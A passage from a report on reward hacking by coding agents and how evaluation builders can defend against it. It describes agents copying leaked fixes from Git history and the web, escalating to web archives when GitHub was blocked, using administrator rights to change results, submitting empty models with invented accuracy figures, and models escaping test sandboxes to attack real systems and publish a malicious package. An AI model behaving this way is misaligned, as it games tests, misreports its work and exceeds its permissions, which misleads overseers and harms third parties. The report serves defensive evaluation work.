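All these fixes depend on people, and coding agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. Suppose a team receives 200 pull requests a week from agents, and an owner needs ten minutes to check a change to a protected file. If 5% of the requests touch pipeline files, approving them takes 100 minutes a week. If 60% touch tests and an owner must approve those too, the 120 requests add 20 hours. Exempting requests that only add tests might reduce the 120 to 30, which would take five hours.

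Teams should require an owner to approve every change to the pipeline or the merge rules, because these reviews take little time and one bad edit can weaken every later check. For changes to tests, reviewers should focus on removed tests and loosened checks. The pipeline can shorten each review by listing which tests a change removes or skips and how many ran before and after it.

A reviewer model can read every request first. Vaid's result of one approval in 172 is encouraging, but the cheats were in short programs with a single faulty test. A weakened setting in a large change may be much harder to spot. Owners can grow careless when they approve dozens of similar requests. A team can measure this by occasionally submitting a harmless change that weakens a check and seeing whether anyone objects before the merge.

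## Answers that are found instead of worked out

Held-out tests accept a correct fix wherever it came from. If a project's developers have already published the fix, an agent can find it, copy it and pass without touching the tests, the test runner or the pipeline. The code works, but the score no longer shows that the agent can fix such bugs itself.

Suppose `primes.py` belongs to a public library that once contained the faulty loop, which reports 4, 9 and 25 as prime. A user reported the bug and the developers fixed it. If a benchmark builder turns this bug into a task in the way SWE-bench does, the task has a published answer, which the agent may find in several places:

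- *Repository history.* The builder usually copies the whole project and then steps back to the version from before the fix, which can leave the later commits in the copy.
- *The web.* The developers' pull request shows the fix, and copies of the benchmark may show the held-out tests as well.
- *Installed packages.* The sandbox may contain a later release of the library, or the agent may be able to download one.
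- *Stray files.* The builder may have left the reference solution or an uncleaned copy of the project in a temporary folder.

### Finding an answer and remembering one

A model can also reproduce a fix that it saw in training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Researchers disagree about whether that is cheating. Gui treats it as honest work, because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. In the NVIDIA study *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) count it as a shortcut if the agent writes code from its memory of the project's later versions. Looked-up and memorised answers both inflate a benchmark score. A builder can delete a file or block a website to stop an agent from looking up an answer but can't remove a memory, so the only dependable remedy for memorised answers is a task the model has never seen.

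The finished code doesn't reveal whether the agent found the answer or worked it out. In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) published a comparison of submitted solutions with the reference fixes. On average, 6.7% of a submission's solutions on SWE-bench Verified contained the reference fix word for word, ignoring comments. Some matches may be innocent, since a one-line bug often has one natural fix. The check also misses copies that the agent has slightly rewritten. But it is easy to run, and the maintainers planned to question any submission with a match rate above 20%.

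### The SWE-bench history leak

Git, the software that records the history of most software projects, keeps later commits when someone moves the project back to an earlier one, even if they also delete the branches and tags that point to the later commits. Those commits stay in Git's storage until a clean-up deletes them, and by default the clean-up keeps recent ones.

In September 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents were reading these later commits. NIST cited this behavior that year as an example of cheating in evaluations. The maintainers removed the later commits from the task images and did more cleaning in early 2026, but copies that people had already downloaded still contained the commits.

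Several related benchmarks had the same flaw, which also affected training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a training run at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, enough to top the public ranking, but its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. The agent was searching the uncleaned history for commits that matched its task.

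### Cursor's audit

Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer, measured how much retrieval contributes to scores. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports the company's audit of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at its highest effort setting. An auditing agent read the task and the full record of each run, without knowing whether the run had passed, and judged whether Opus had retrieved the known fix. It judged that Opus had done so in 63% of the successful runs. Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the repository's history in 9%. Cursor's images predated the SWE-bench repair.

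Cursor then replaced each project's history with a single commit, blocked network access except to a list of package sites, and ran the benchmarks again. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point. The table gives results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages.

| Model and effort setting | Open setup | Strict setup | Fall in points |
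|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |

Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the open setup but by 6 in the strict setup, so more than half of the apparent progress depended on access that the strict setup removed. The GPT models show no such trend. Opus 4.8 lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower effort settings and more than 8 at the top two.

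If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1% score, the 63% means that Opus 4.8 passed about 400 of the 731 tasks with a retrieved fix. The strict setup lowered the score by only about 100 tasks, so the model could apparently have passed roughly three quarters of the 400 without looking anything up. Some of the drop may also come from honest runs that failed because they needed a blocked website. Jain says the rates depend on the prompt, and that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

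### Blocking retrieval during training

The Qwen team had already encountered this problem in reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (February 2026) describes training agents on GitHub tasks after the usual precautions of removing branches, tags and the stored link to the online repository. Later in training, the agents began trying to reconnect the project to GitHub or download it again.

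Agents use the network to read documentation and install packages, so the team didn't want to cut it off. Instead, they added a filter that blocked any command containing both a repository address and the name of a tool that can fetch it, and told the agent that the command was prohibited. After inspecting records of runs by hand, the team concluded that the filter had effectively eliminated reward hacking. With the filter on, the average run grew from 50 steps to 130 as training progressed. As agents became more capable without the filter, they got better at extracting answers through Git.

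The report doesn't give the number of runs the team inspected, and a command filter recognises only the requests its author expected. After Poolside blocked GitHub, agents looked for solutions in web archives, package registries and another code-hosting site, though not always successfully. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes similar escalation elsewhere and lists METR's reports of models looking for hidden tests. A command filter is a useful addition to network limits but a weak substitute for them.

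### Searching where there is nothing to find

Gui's *Coding or Cheating?*, from November 2026, tested whether models still look for answers when none are available. The 20 tasks came from a private collection based on Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed all later commits, blocked the network and installed few packages. Agents could read the code but not change it, and had to propose a fix. Eight models, all from Chinese developers, attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline.

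Gui sorted the searches into three levels of severity. At the lowest level, the agent looked for later commits through Git's normal commands or tried to reach the original repository online. At the middle level, it searched Git's internal storage for commits that no branch pointed to. At the highest level, it left the repository and searched the rest of the disk for newer source code or hidden tests, or probed the limits of the sandbox.

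Nearly all of the eight models searched, but some did so far more often than others. Both MiniMax models searched on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 searched on only one, a build problem where checking the installed packages was a normal part of the work. More models generally searched on harder tasks. None searched when the task was to correct an email address in a file header or add one entry to a format description, but seven of the eight did on a difficult LLVM task about debugging information. Agents usually made an honest attempt first and began searching when they got stuck.

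These results don't show how common searching is in ordinary work. Gui chose tasks that were hard enough to provoke it, and some of the recorded actions, such as listing installed libraries, can be innocent. Difficulty is also measured indirectly, by the variation in reward over repeated runs, which is highest when a model sometimes succeeds and low when it always fails.

In the baseline, Opus 4.8 showed nothing suspicious except the package check on the build problem, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the habit. This is puzzling because five months earlier Cursor had found that the same model retrieved fixes in most of its successful runs. The two studies used different prompts, tools and tasks, and Cursor's figure comes from the highest effort setting, so the low count in one sealed setup doesn't show that Opus 4.8 will ignore an available answer.

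### Where the habit comes from

Gui argues that models learn to search for answers as a shortcut when their training environments leak answers and searching earns reward, and that the habit persists where nothing leaks. The Qwen and Poolside training runs support the first part of this argument, since agents in both exploited leaks more as training went on.

*SWE-Master* (2026) describes a model trained with retrieval blocked throughout. The finished model did slightly worse when the block was removed, which the developers attribute to its never having learned to use the shortcut well. But the model had tried to look up fixes during the project. Leaky training may therefore make models more skilled and persistent at looking up fixes, more than it gives them the idea.

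The idea could come from imitation. Developers often train a new model on records of an older model's work. Wang (2026) found, in a small test environment called Countdown-Code, that a model can learn reward hacking even when only a small fraction of these records contain it. The idea could also come from ordinary programming, where it is good practice to check whether someone has already fixed a bug.

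Ludwig and colleagues provide the best test of this last explanation. They ran three models on SWE-bench Multilingual with later commits removed. The standard prompt neither allowed nor forbade looking up the fix. An alternative prompt told the agent to write its own solution, listed the forbidden sources and warned that any outside help would disqualify the work. Three judge models voted on whether the agent attempted a shortcut in each run, including the use of memory.

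| Model | Prompt | Network | Runs with an attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Standard | On | 60.7% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Standard | Off | 58.7% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Own solution | On | 14.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Standard | On | 84.7% | 87.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Standard | Off | 83.3% | 75.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Own solution | On | 9.8% | 75.3% |
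| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Standard | On | 90.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Standard | Off | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Own solution | On | 13.8% | 76.9% |

Turning off the network lowered scores but hardly changed how often agents tried to search, which fits Gui's account of a persistent habit. The instruction cut attempts sharply and lowered scores by about as much as turning off the network did. Much of the searching therefore depends on whether the agent thinks the task allows it, rather than on a fixed reflex.

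The instruction probably works less well than the table suggests. The researchers checked 100 Qwen3.8 runs under the new prompt with the network on and found attempts in 33, while the judge models found them in 21. The researchers had favoured tasks whose results differed between setups, so neither figure estimates the overall rate.

Greater ability alone is a poor explanation for why models search for answers. It would fit the Claude results in Cursor's audit, but not the GPT results or Gui's finding that Opus 4.8 searched less than several smaller models. Most likely, models learn the idea of searching from several sources, training in environments that leak answers makes them better at it, and hard tasks with vague prompts make them more likely to do it. None of these studies tested this directly by training two copies of one model, one with leaked answers and one without, and counting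 how often each searches in a sealed environment.

### Removing the answer

*Truncated history.* Superconductor, a company that runs coding agents on its own benchmark, keeps the starting commit and everything before it. It removes all other branches, tags and links, clears Git's log of past positions and deletes whatever is then unreachable. Cursor's single-commit version is simpler and harder to get wrong, but the agent loses the project's history, which programmers use to find out when and why a bug appeared. Truncation is the better choice if the builder lists every commit left in the finished image, including commits that no branch points to, and confirms that none is later than the starting commit.

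*Offline package mirrors.* Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes the strictest arrangement, with dependencies already installed and no network access. If agents need to choose packages themselves, the builder can supply a local mirror, which is a fixed copy of a package collection. The mirror should leave out the project under repair and any package that contains a copy of it. Someone has to make sure the mirror continues to include the packages that honest solutions need.

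*Lists of permitted sites.* Some tasks need the live web, such as one in Terminal-Bench that starts from an online video. A list of permitted sites takes less work than a mirror, but if it includes a public package registry, the agent may be able to download the fixed release of the library it is repairing. Poolside saw an agent try to download another release of the project it was working on. Jain calls Cursor's list a best-effort control. Poolside also found it hard to block GitHub, because Poolside's setup and grading scripts fetched packages from there. Installing those packages when building the image avoids this conflict.

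Before release, the builder should search the whole image for distinctive lines from the reference fix and the held-out tests, including in packages, caches and compressed files. A text search misses compiled programs. In one task about jq, a command-line tool for data files, the image contained a version of jq that already included the fix. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug with it, inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it. Builders can catch this by trying to reproduce the reported bug with every installed copy of the program.

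*Newly written tasks.* If a task has no published solution, the agent has little to find and no memorised solution to recall. Ludwig and colleagues ran the same three models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks. With the standard prompt, agents attempted shortcuts in 55% to 89% of runs, but at most 7.7% of runs both used one successfully and passed. Writing such tasks takes a lot of work, and they lose their advantage once solutions appear online. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a less laborious approach, an automated pipeline that keeps collecting recent tasks from GitHub. Recent tasks reduce the risk of memorised answers, but their fixes are still public, so the builder also has to seal the repository history and restrict network access.

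### When looking up an answer is legitimate

If a company asks an agent to fix a bug in a library it uses, finding the developers' own fix may be the best result, provided the licence allows copying and the agent says where the code came from. The same search invalidates a benchmark meant to measure whether the agent can work out a fix itself. Jain accepts that some evaluations should leave the web and the project's history open because they test how well agents use such material.

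Benchmarks have borderline cases too. In a Terminal-Bench task on reconstructing an image-rendering program, an agent found a well-known small renderer on its author's website and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues do not call this outright cheating, because relating a problem to a solved one is a basic engineering skill. Past commits cause similar confusion. *FrogNano* (2026) tells its judge model that reading them is normal debugging but reading the future fix is a leak, and that confusing the two is the most common source of false accusations.

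The instruction should therefore name the sources an agent may use. For the prime library, it could permit the project's history up to the starting commit, the Python documentation and the source code of other packages. It could forbid later versions of the library, discussions of this bug and published solutions to the task. It should also either permit similar code from other projects, with a note of where it came from, or forbid it. Ludwig and colleagues also forbid agents from recalling the original code, but a builder can't enforce that, and a model may be unable to trace an idea to its source.

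## Permissions the task does not need

Removing an agent's network connection prevents it from looking up a published fix, whether or not it would obey an instruction not to. The same applies to any other access the task doesn't need. An over-granted permission is access that the agent has but doesn't need: a network connection, a credential (such as a password or access token), a right to change files, administrator rights or a tool.

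The remedy is the principle of least privilege, which limits every program and user to the permissions their job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They treat reading and writing as separate permissions, so a builder can grant one without the other.

A permission the task does not need makes no difference to an agent that works as instructed, but an agent under pressure to score well can use it to cheat. A network connection lets the agent reach published answers and other people's computers. A credential lets it act in someone else's name. Write access to a grading file lets it change the result, and administrator rights let it undo many of the sandbox's other restrictions.

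OpenAI describes a case from training in which an agent had to set the time shown on a post, but the website had no function for this. The agent explored the sandbox, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time. It received the reward, so training reinforced this kind of exploration.

### How often agents take an available shortcut

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take shortcuts on tasks they could also solve honestly. The tasks cover data processing, log analysis, speeding up programs and rebuilding datasets from fragments. Agents attempt the steps separately or in chains, where each step uses the previous step's results.

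The shortcuts come from ordinary carelessness in the setup. Grading scripts are in the agent's workspace, and data meant for the grader is next to the task's inputs. Thaman reports adding no weaknesses on purpose, although the original setup included decoy files. The prompt does not mention grading or monitoring.

In one task, agents had to find certain request numbers in a 50 MB log, which takes about eight actions. OpenAI's o3 did it in two by finding an index that belonged to the grader and copying the numbers from it. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a machine-learning model. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

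Thaman scored correctness and cheating separately, so a run can count as both a correct solution and an exploit. Each of the 13 models attempted 40 single tasks and 35 chains. The harder versions of the tasks have the same shortcuts but take more work to solve honestly.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
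| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
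| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for V3, with a similar gap in all four groups of tasks. This is good evidence that the later training caused the gap, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the later training differed in other ways too.

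Every model cheated more on the harder tasks, where a successful honest run took a median of 23 actions instead of 12. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be reliable on their own. Exploit rates also rose sharply in chains of five steps, the shortest chains that include work the agent can't check for itself. So a builder can't assume an agent that ignores spare permissions on easy tasks will ignore them on hard ones.

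All 13 models are now old. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven more recent agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. This rate isn't comparable with the 13-model benchmark's, because *BAITBENCH* was designed to tempt agents, while the other benchmark mostly copied common practice.

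### What restricting access achieved

Thaman then tried four closures, first separately and then together.

| Closure | What it changes | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original setup | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | File names or embedded codes differ in every run | 5.2% |
| Step verification | The grader checks that the agent really did each step | 4.4% |
| Restricted file access | The agent sees only the files that the task requires | 4.1% |
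| Protected evaluation boundaries | The grader runs outside the sandbox, accepts only strictly formatted results and protects its files from changes | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

The two closures that work mainly by removing permissions had the largest effects. Restricting file access cut exploits by 37%, and protecting the evaluation boundaries cut them by 42%. The reductions from the four closures used separately add up to 8.5 points, more than the total of 6.5 points, so some closures must block the same exploits. Using all four together still worked much better than using any one alone.

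The four changes had little effect on honest work. Agents solved 83.2% of tasks before the changes and 82.8% with all four in place, a difference well within chance variation. Least privilege should have this result, since an honest agent loses only access it wasn't using.

The 0.8% isn't an attack success rate like those that Zeng and colleagues measured, because Thaman's agents were trying to complete tasks and had no instruction to attack the verifier. Thaman identified exploits by applying fixed rules to logs, and those rules could miss a new kind. Thaman doesn't explain why the 6.5% baseline is higher than the 4.6% average of the models' rates on standard tasks. None of the sandboxes had network access, so the benchmark can't show what happens when agents have network access they don't need.

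### Open networks in the incidents of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs cybersecurity tests that ask models to find a hidden code by breaking into simulated systems, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules.

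All five models that AISI tested tried to cheat without being prompted to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports how often each model did so over 475 runs: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Models searched the internet for solutions, tried to gain extra privileges on machines that weren't the target, and probed the evaluation software. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and suggests that the details of training matter more.

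The agents in these tests were asked to hack, so the rates may not apply to ordinary coding. But the sandboxes need the same kinds of permissions, and several incidents in 2026 show the harm that an unnecessary permission can cause.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident in September. In all four, the models had internet access that their tasks didn't need. The targets were fictional, and Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at a testing partner had left the connection open.

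In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Such behaviour was rare. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs in total. But even a small chance of misuse becomes a serious risk when a developer runs that many tests.

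In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had misread evidence that the targets were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic then removed the connection. Under the rules in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a sandbox for cybersecurity tests has no internet access by default. It may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. Before the incidents, Anthropic had blocked outbound traffic from its own computing clusters and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems, but it had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by partners.

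AISI had its own incident in July, but in that case the task did need some network access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute gave agents internet access so they could download tools. The connection also let them create accounts and send messages, and in 10 of 122 runs agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. AISI is now building finer network controls into these tests and requires a specific reason for any internet access. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved, so permissions need to be reviewed again for each new generation of models.

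Also in July, OpenAI models left their test sandboxes through a shared package server and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had already withdrawn the agents' shared credential for that server after an earlier compromise. It then removed the server and limited outbound connections to approved destinations.

### A permission list for a bug fix

Suppose the task is to repair the faulty loop in `primes.py`. The builder copies the whole project into a container with default settings and runs the harness and the verifier there too. In Docker, a widely used container system, programs by default run as administrator, can connect to the internet and have no memory limit.

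| Permission in this container | Does the fix require it? | Entry in the final list |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project and its history | Yes, up to the starting commit | Read only, with later commits removed |
| Change the source code | Yes | Edit a working copy and submit `primes.py` |
| Change the visible tests | No | Read the originals |
| Run Python and the visible tests | Yes | Allow |
| Act as administrator | No, because the tools are already installed | Use an ordinary account |
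| Connect to the internet | No | Block |
| Install packages | No | Block |
| Use the project's GitHub token | No, because the harness collects the result | Remove |
| Read the key for the language model | No, because only the harness uses it | Keep it with the harness, outside the sandbox |
| Read or change grading files and the reward | No | Keep them outside the sandbox |
| Use unlimited memory and processor time | No | Set a limit well above what honest solutions use |

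Thaman's file access policy is a good model for the rest of the setup. A read-only folder holds the task's inputs, a scratch folder holds work in progress, and a third folder holds finished output. The grader reads only the output folder. In the prime task, the agent would copy the project into the scratch folder, repair and test it there, and put the new `primes.py` in the output folder.

A builder can check such a list by recording which files, programs and network addresses the reference solution and several honest agents use. Anything that neither the solution nor the agents use is probably unnecessary. Some of what they use may be unnecessary too, because an agent may install a package just to save time. The builder should therefore remove the doubtful permissions and measure the benign solve rate again.

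### Networks, credentials and accounts

If a task needs only certain websites, the builder can limit access to an allowlist, which is a list of permitted sites. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "fail-safe defaults" for the general principle of blocking whatever isn't expressly permitted.

The allowlist should also restrict what the agent may do at each destination. Many sites that offer downloads also accept uploads, so an agent that only needs to fetch files should be allowed only to download. The control has to be outside the sandbox, where an agent with administrator rights can't switch it off. Any permitted server needs its own limits too, since the agent may be able to reach the internet through it. For this reason OpenAI now restricts network access at two independent layers, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster.

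When a task requires a login, for example to a private package collection, the builder can issue a short-lived credential that permits only downloads from that collection and expires when the run ends. Any copy the agent makes then stops working too. In a long run, a credential that lasts until the end can be misused for longer, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The harness can instead use a credential that expires sooner and renew it during the run, or a program outside the sandbox can hold the credential and add it to approved requests, so that the agent never sees it.

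Separate accounts for the agent and the verifier protect the expected answers and the reward file. If the two share an account, an investigator reading the logs may be unable to tell which of them changed a file. Giving every run its own account also lets the investigator see which agent did what.

### Checking that the sandbox is closed

Anthropic's incidents happened because the sandbox didn't match its description, and nobody had checked. Before each run, a small program can use the agent's account to try everything the list forbids. It can try to contact an outside address, read the grading files, write to the input folder and gain administrator rights. The run should begin only if every attempt fails.

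An attempt can also fail for the wrong reason. If the outside address is offline, an open sandbox looks closed. The builder can rule this out by making the same attempt from a machine with internet access, where it should succeed. The program should also confirm that the permitted actions work.

Fixed checks cover only the routes their author thought of, so Anthropic also recommends having the model under test look for a way out of the sandbox before the evaluation starts. People supervise this closely, the sandbox has no internet connection, and the model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. This takes more time, but a builder can do it once for a design that many runs share.

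Anthropic advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the sandbox, the first sentence is still a valid instruction, but the second becomes false, and an agent that believes it may mistake real systems for simulated ones.

### When a task needs more access

Least privilege backfires when the builder removes something the task requires. Honest agents then fail, so the benchmark understates their ability. The restriction can also provoke the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In one OpenAI training task, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files linked from the web but had no internet access, so it tried to reach the internet through the package server.

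The same happened on a larger scale in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board came from this unsolved group. It is hard to tell which of these tasks are impossible and which are only difficult, but a builder can at least confirm that a task is solvable by running a known solution under the final permissions.

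The agent can request permissions that nobody foresaw it would need. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is necessary. The agent's request could name the resource, the action and the reason. A program outside the sandbox would approve routine requests, such as one for a package from a fixed local collection, and refuse forbidden ones. Any other request would go to a person, who could grant access to that one resource until the run ends.

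OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary tests on runs from the Hugging Face incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic estimates that its own version would have blocked two of its three main incidents. Such a reviewer can help decide on new requests, but it will miss some cases, so the builder should still remove plainly unnecessary permissions.

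Benchmarks need stricter rules, since nobody can answer requests during thousands of runs and every agent should have the same chances. The builder can decide in advance which extra permissions are available and offer them to all agents. The builder should record and refuse any other request, but still count the run towards the score. Otherwise, an agent could raise its average by requesting access whenever a task looked hard. When several honest agents request the same permission, the builder should check whether the task requires it and, if so, make it available and rerun all the agents.

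## Mutation testing and how its score can be gamed

The closures so far mostly protect tests that the agent didn't write. But agents also write tests, either because the task asks for them or to check their own code. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, point out that an agent can base its code and its test on the same misunderstanding, so that the test accepts the faulty result. Careless tests can also accept faulty code. For example, a test for `is_prime` that calls the function on ten numbers and checks only that it returns something will accept almost any version of the function.

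Coverage, a common measure of test quality, would miss this. It is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, so ten well-chosen calls can run every line of `is_prime` without checking any answers. Mutation testing measures whether the tests detect faults. A tool runs the tests on many altered copies of a correct program, called mutants, each with one small fault. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

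### How well agents write tests

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents detailed written specifications of 165 open-source programs and asked for a complete test suite for each. Each program had a reference implementation and, on average, 74 mutants that each broke one requirement. The reference tests detect every mutant, so a perfect score is possible. In a separate trial, the same agents wrote the programs from the same specifications.

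| Model | Mutants detected | Agent's tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests that the agent's own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

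The agents understood the specifications well enough to build most of the required behaviour, but their tests missed many faults. In one case, a command had to accept several file paths, and a mutant ignored the second path. Claude Opus 5 tested two paths and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6-Sol tested only one. Giving agents a working copy of the program as well as the specification didn't raise their scores. A builder therefore can't assume that an agent that writes good code also writes good tests.

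### Seven mutants of a prime checker

Suppose the agent has to write tests for this correct version of the function:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
    d = 2
    while d * d <= n:
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
        d += 1
    return True
```

The agent submits the five familiar checks, on 1, 2, 7, 10 and 15, and the verifier runs them on seven mutants.

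| Mutant | Change | Effect | Result of the five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `n < 2` becomes `n <= 2` | Reports 2 as not prime | Detected |
| 2 | `n < 2` becomes `n < 1` | Reports 1 as prime | Detected |
| 3 | `d * d <= n` becomes `d * d < n` | Reports 4, 9 and 25 as prime | Missed |
| 4 | The last line returns False | Reports no number as prime | Detected |
| 5 | `d = 2` becomes `d = 0` | Crashes by dividing by zero | Crash |
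| 6 | `d += 1` is missing | Never finishes for 7 or 15 | Timeout |
| 7 | `n % d == 0` becomes `n % d <= 0` | None | Missed |

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, define the score as

MS = K / (C − D − E)

where K is the number of mutants the tests detect, C the number that compile, D the number of duplicates and E the number of equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original. Here C is 7, D is 0 and E is 1, because mutant 7 is equivalent. If crashes and timeouts count as detections, K is 5 and the score is 5/6, or 83%.

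Mutant 3 is the faulty loop from the start of the report, which the five checks miss. Adding a check that 9 is not prime catches it and raises the score to 100%. Developers normally use mutation testing this way, treating each surviving mutant as a sign of a missing test.

### Mutants that no test can detect

Mutant 7 survives because a remainder is never negative in this function, so "equal to zero" and "at most zero" mean the same thing. No fair test can detect it. No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so a tool can't reliably remove every equivalent mutant. Wang, Deng and colleagues leave E out of their calculation because they consider such mutants rare. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. If a fifth of the mutants were equivalent and stayed in the count, perfect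 tests would score only 80%.

A builder can avoid most of the problem by keeping only mutants that a trusted set of tests detects, as *TestSuiteBench* does. An equivalent mutant meets that condition only if a trusted test is faulty. But this filter also removes real faults that the trusted tests miss, so the score doesn't measure whether a test suite can catch them.

Some mutants are detectable but hardly worth the effort of writing a test. Test Double's *Keep your coding agent on task with mutation testing* describes a caching library that skips its clean-up step when the user has set no size limit. A mutant that removes this shortcut produces the same results but does some unnecessary work. The developer could remove the shortcut, complicate the code to make it testable, or accept a score below 100%. An agent that must reach 100% can't accept a lower score, so a builder should set the target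 below 100% or approve such exceptions in advance.

### Rewards designed with gaming in mind

A search found no documented case of a coding agent gaming a mutation tester. It found only rewards and benchmarks whose designers expected agents to do this.

*Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write tests but gives no reward for coverage, because coverage "invites gaming" by tests that only check that a result exists. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a test only for mutants that earlier tests missed, so near-copies of a successful test earn nothing. It also gives a small bonus for precise checks, capped to stop the model from adding checks just to collect the bonus. *GRPO with State Mutations* (2026), on test plans for computer hardware, counts the reward for detecting mutants only once the basic function works.

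These precautions are sensible, but they don't show how often agents would cheat without them. The weaknesses below follow from the rules for computing the score.

### Crashes and timeouts

A crash or hang can reveal a fault even if the test never checks the program's answer. Mutant 5 crashes when called with 2, and mutant 6 hangs when called with 7, so a test that makes both calls but asserts nothing would "detect" both mutants.

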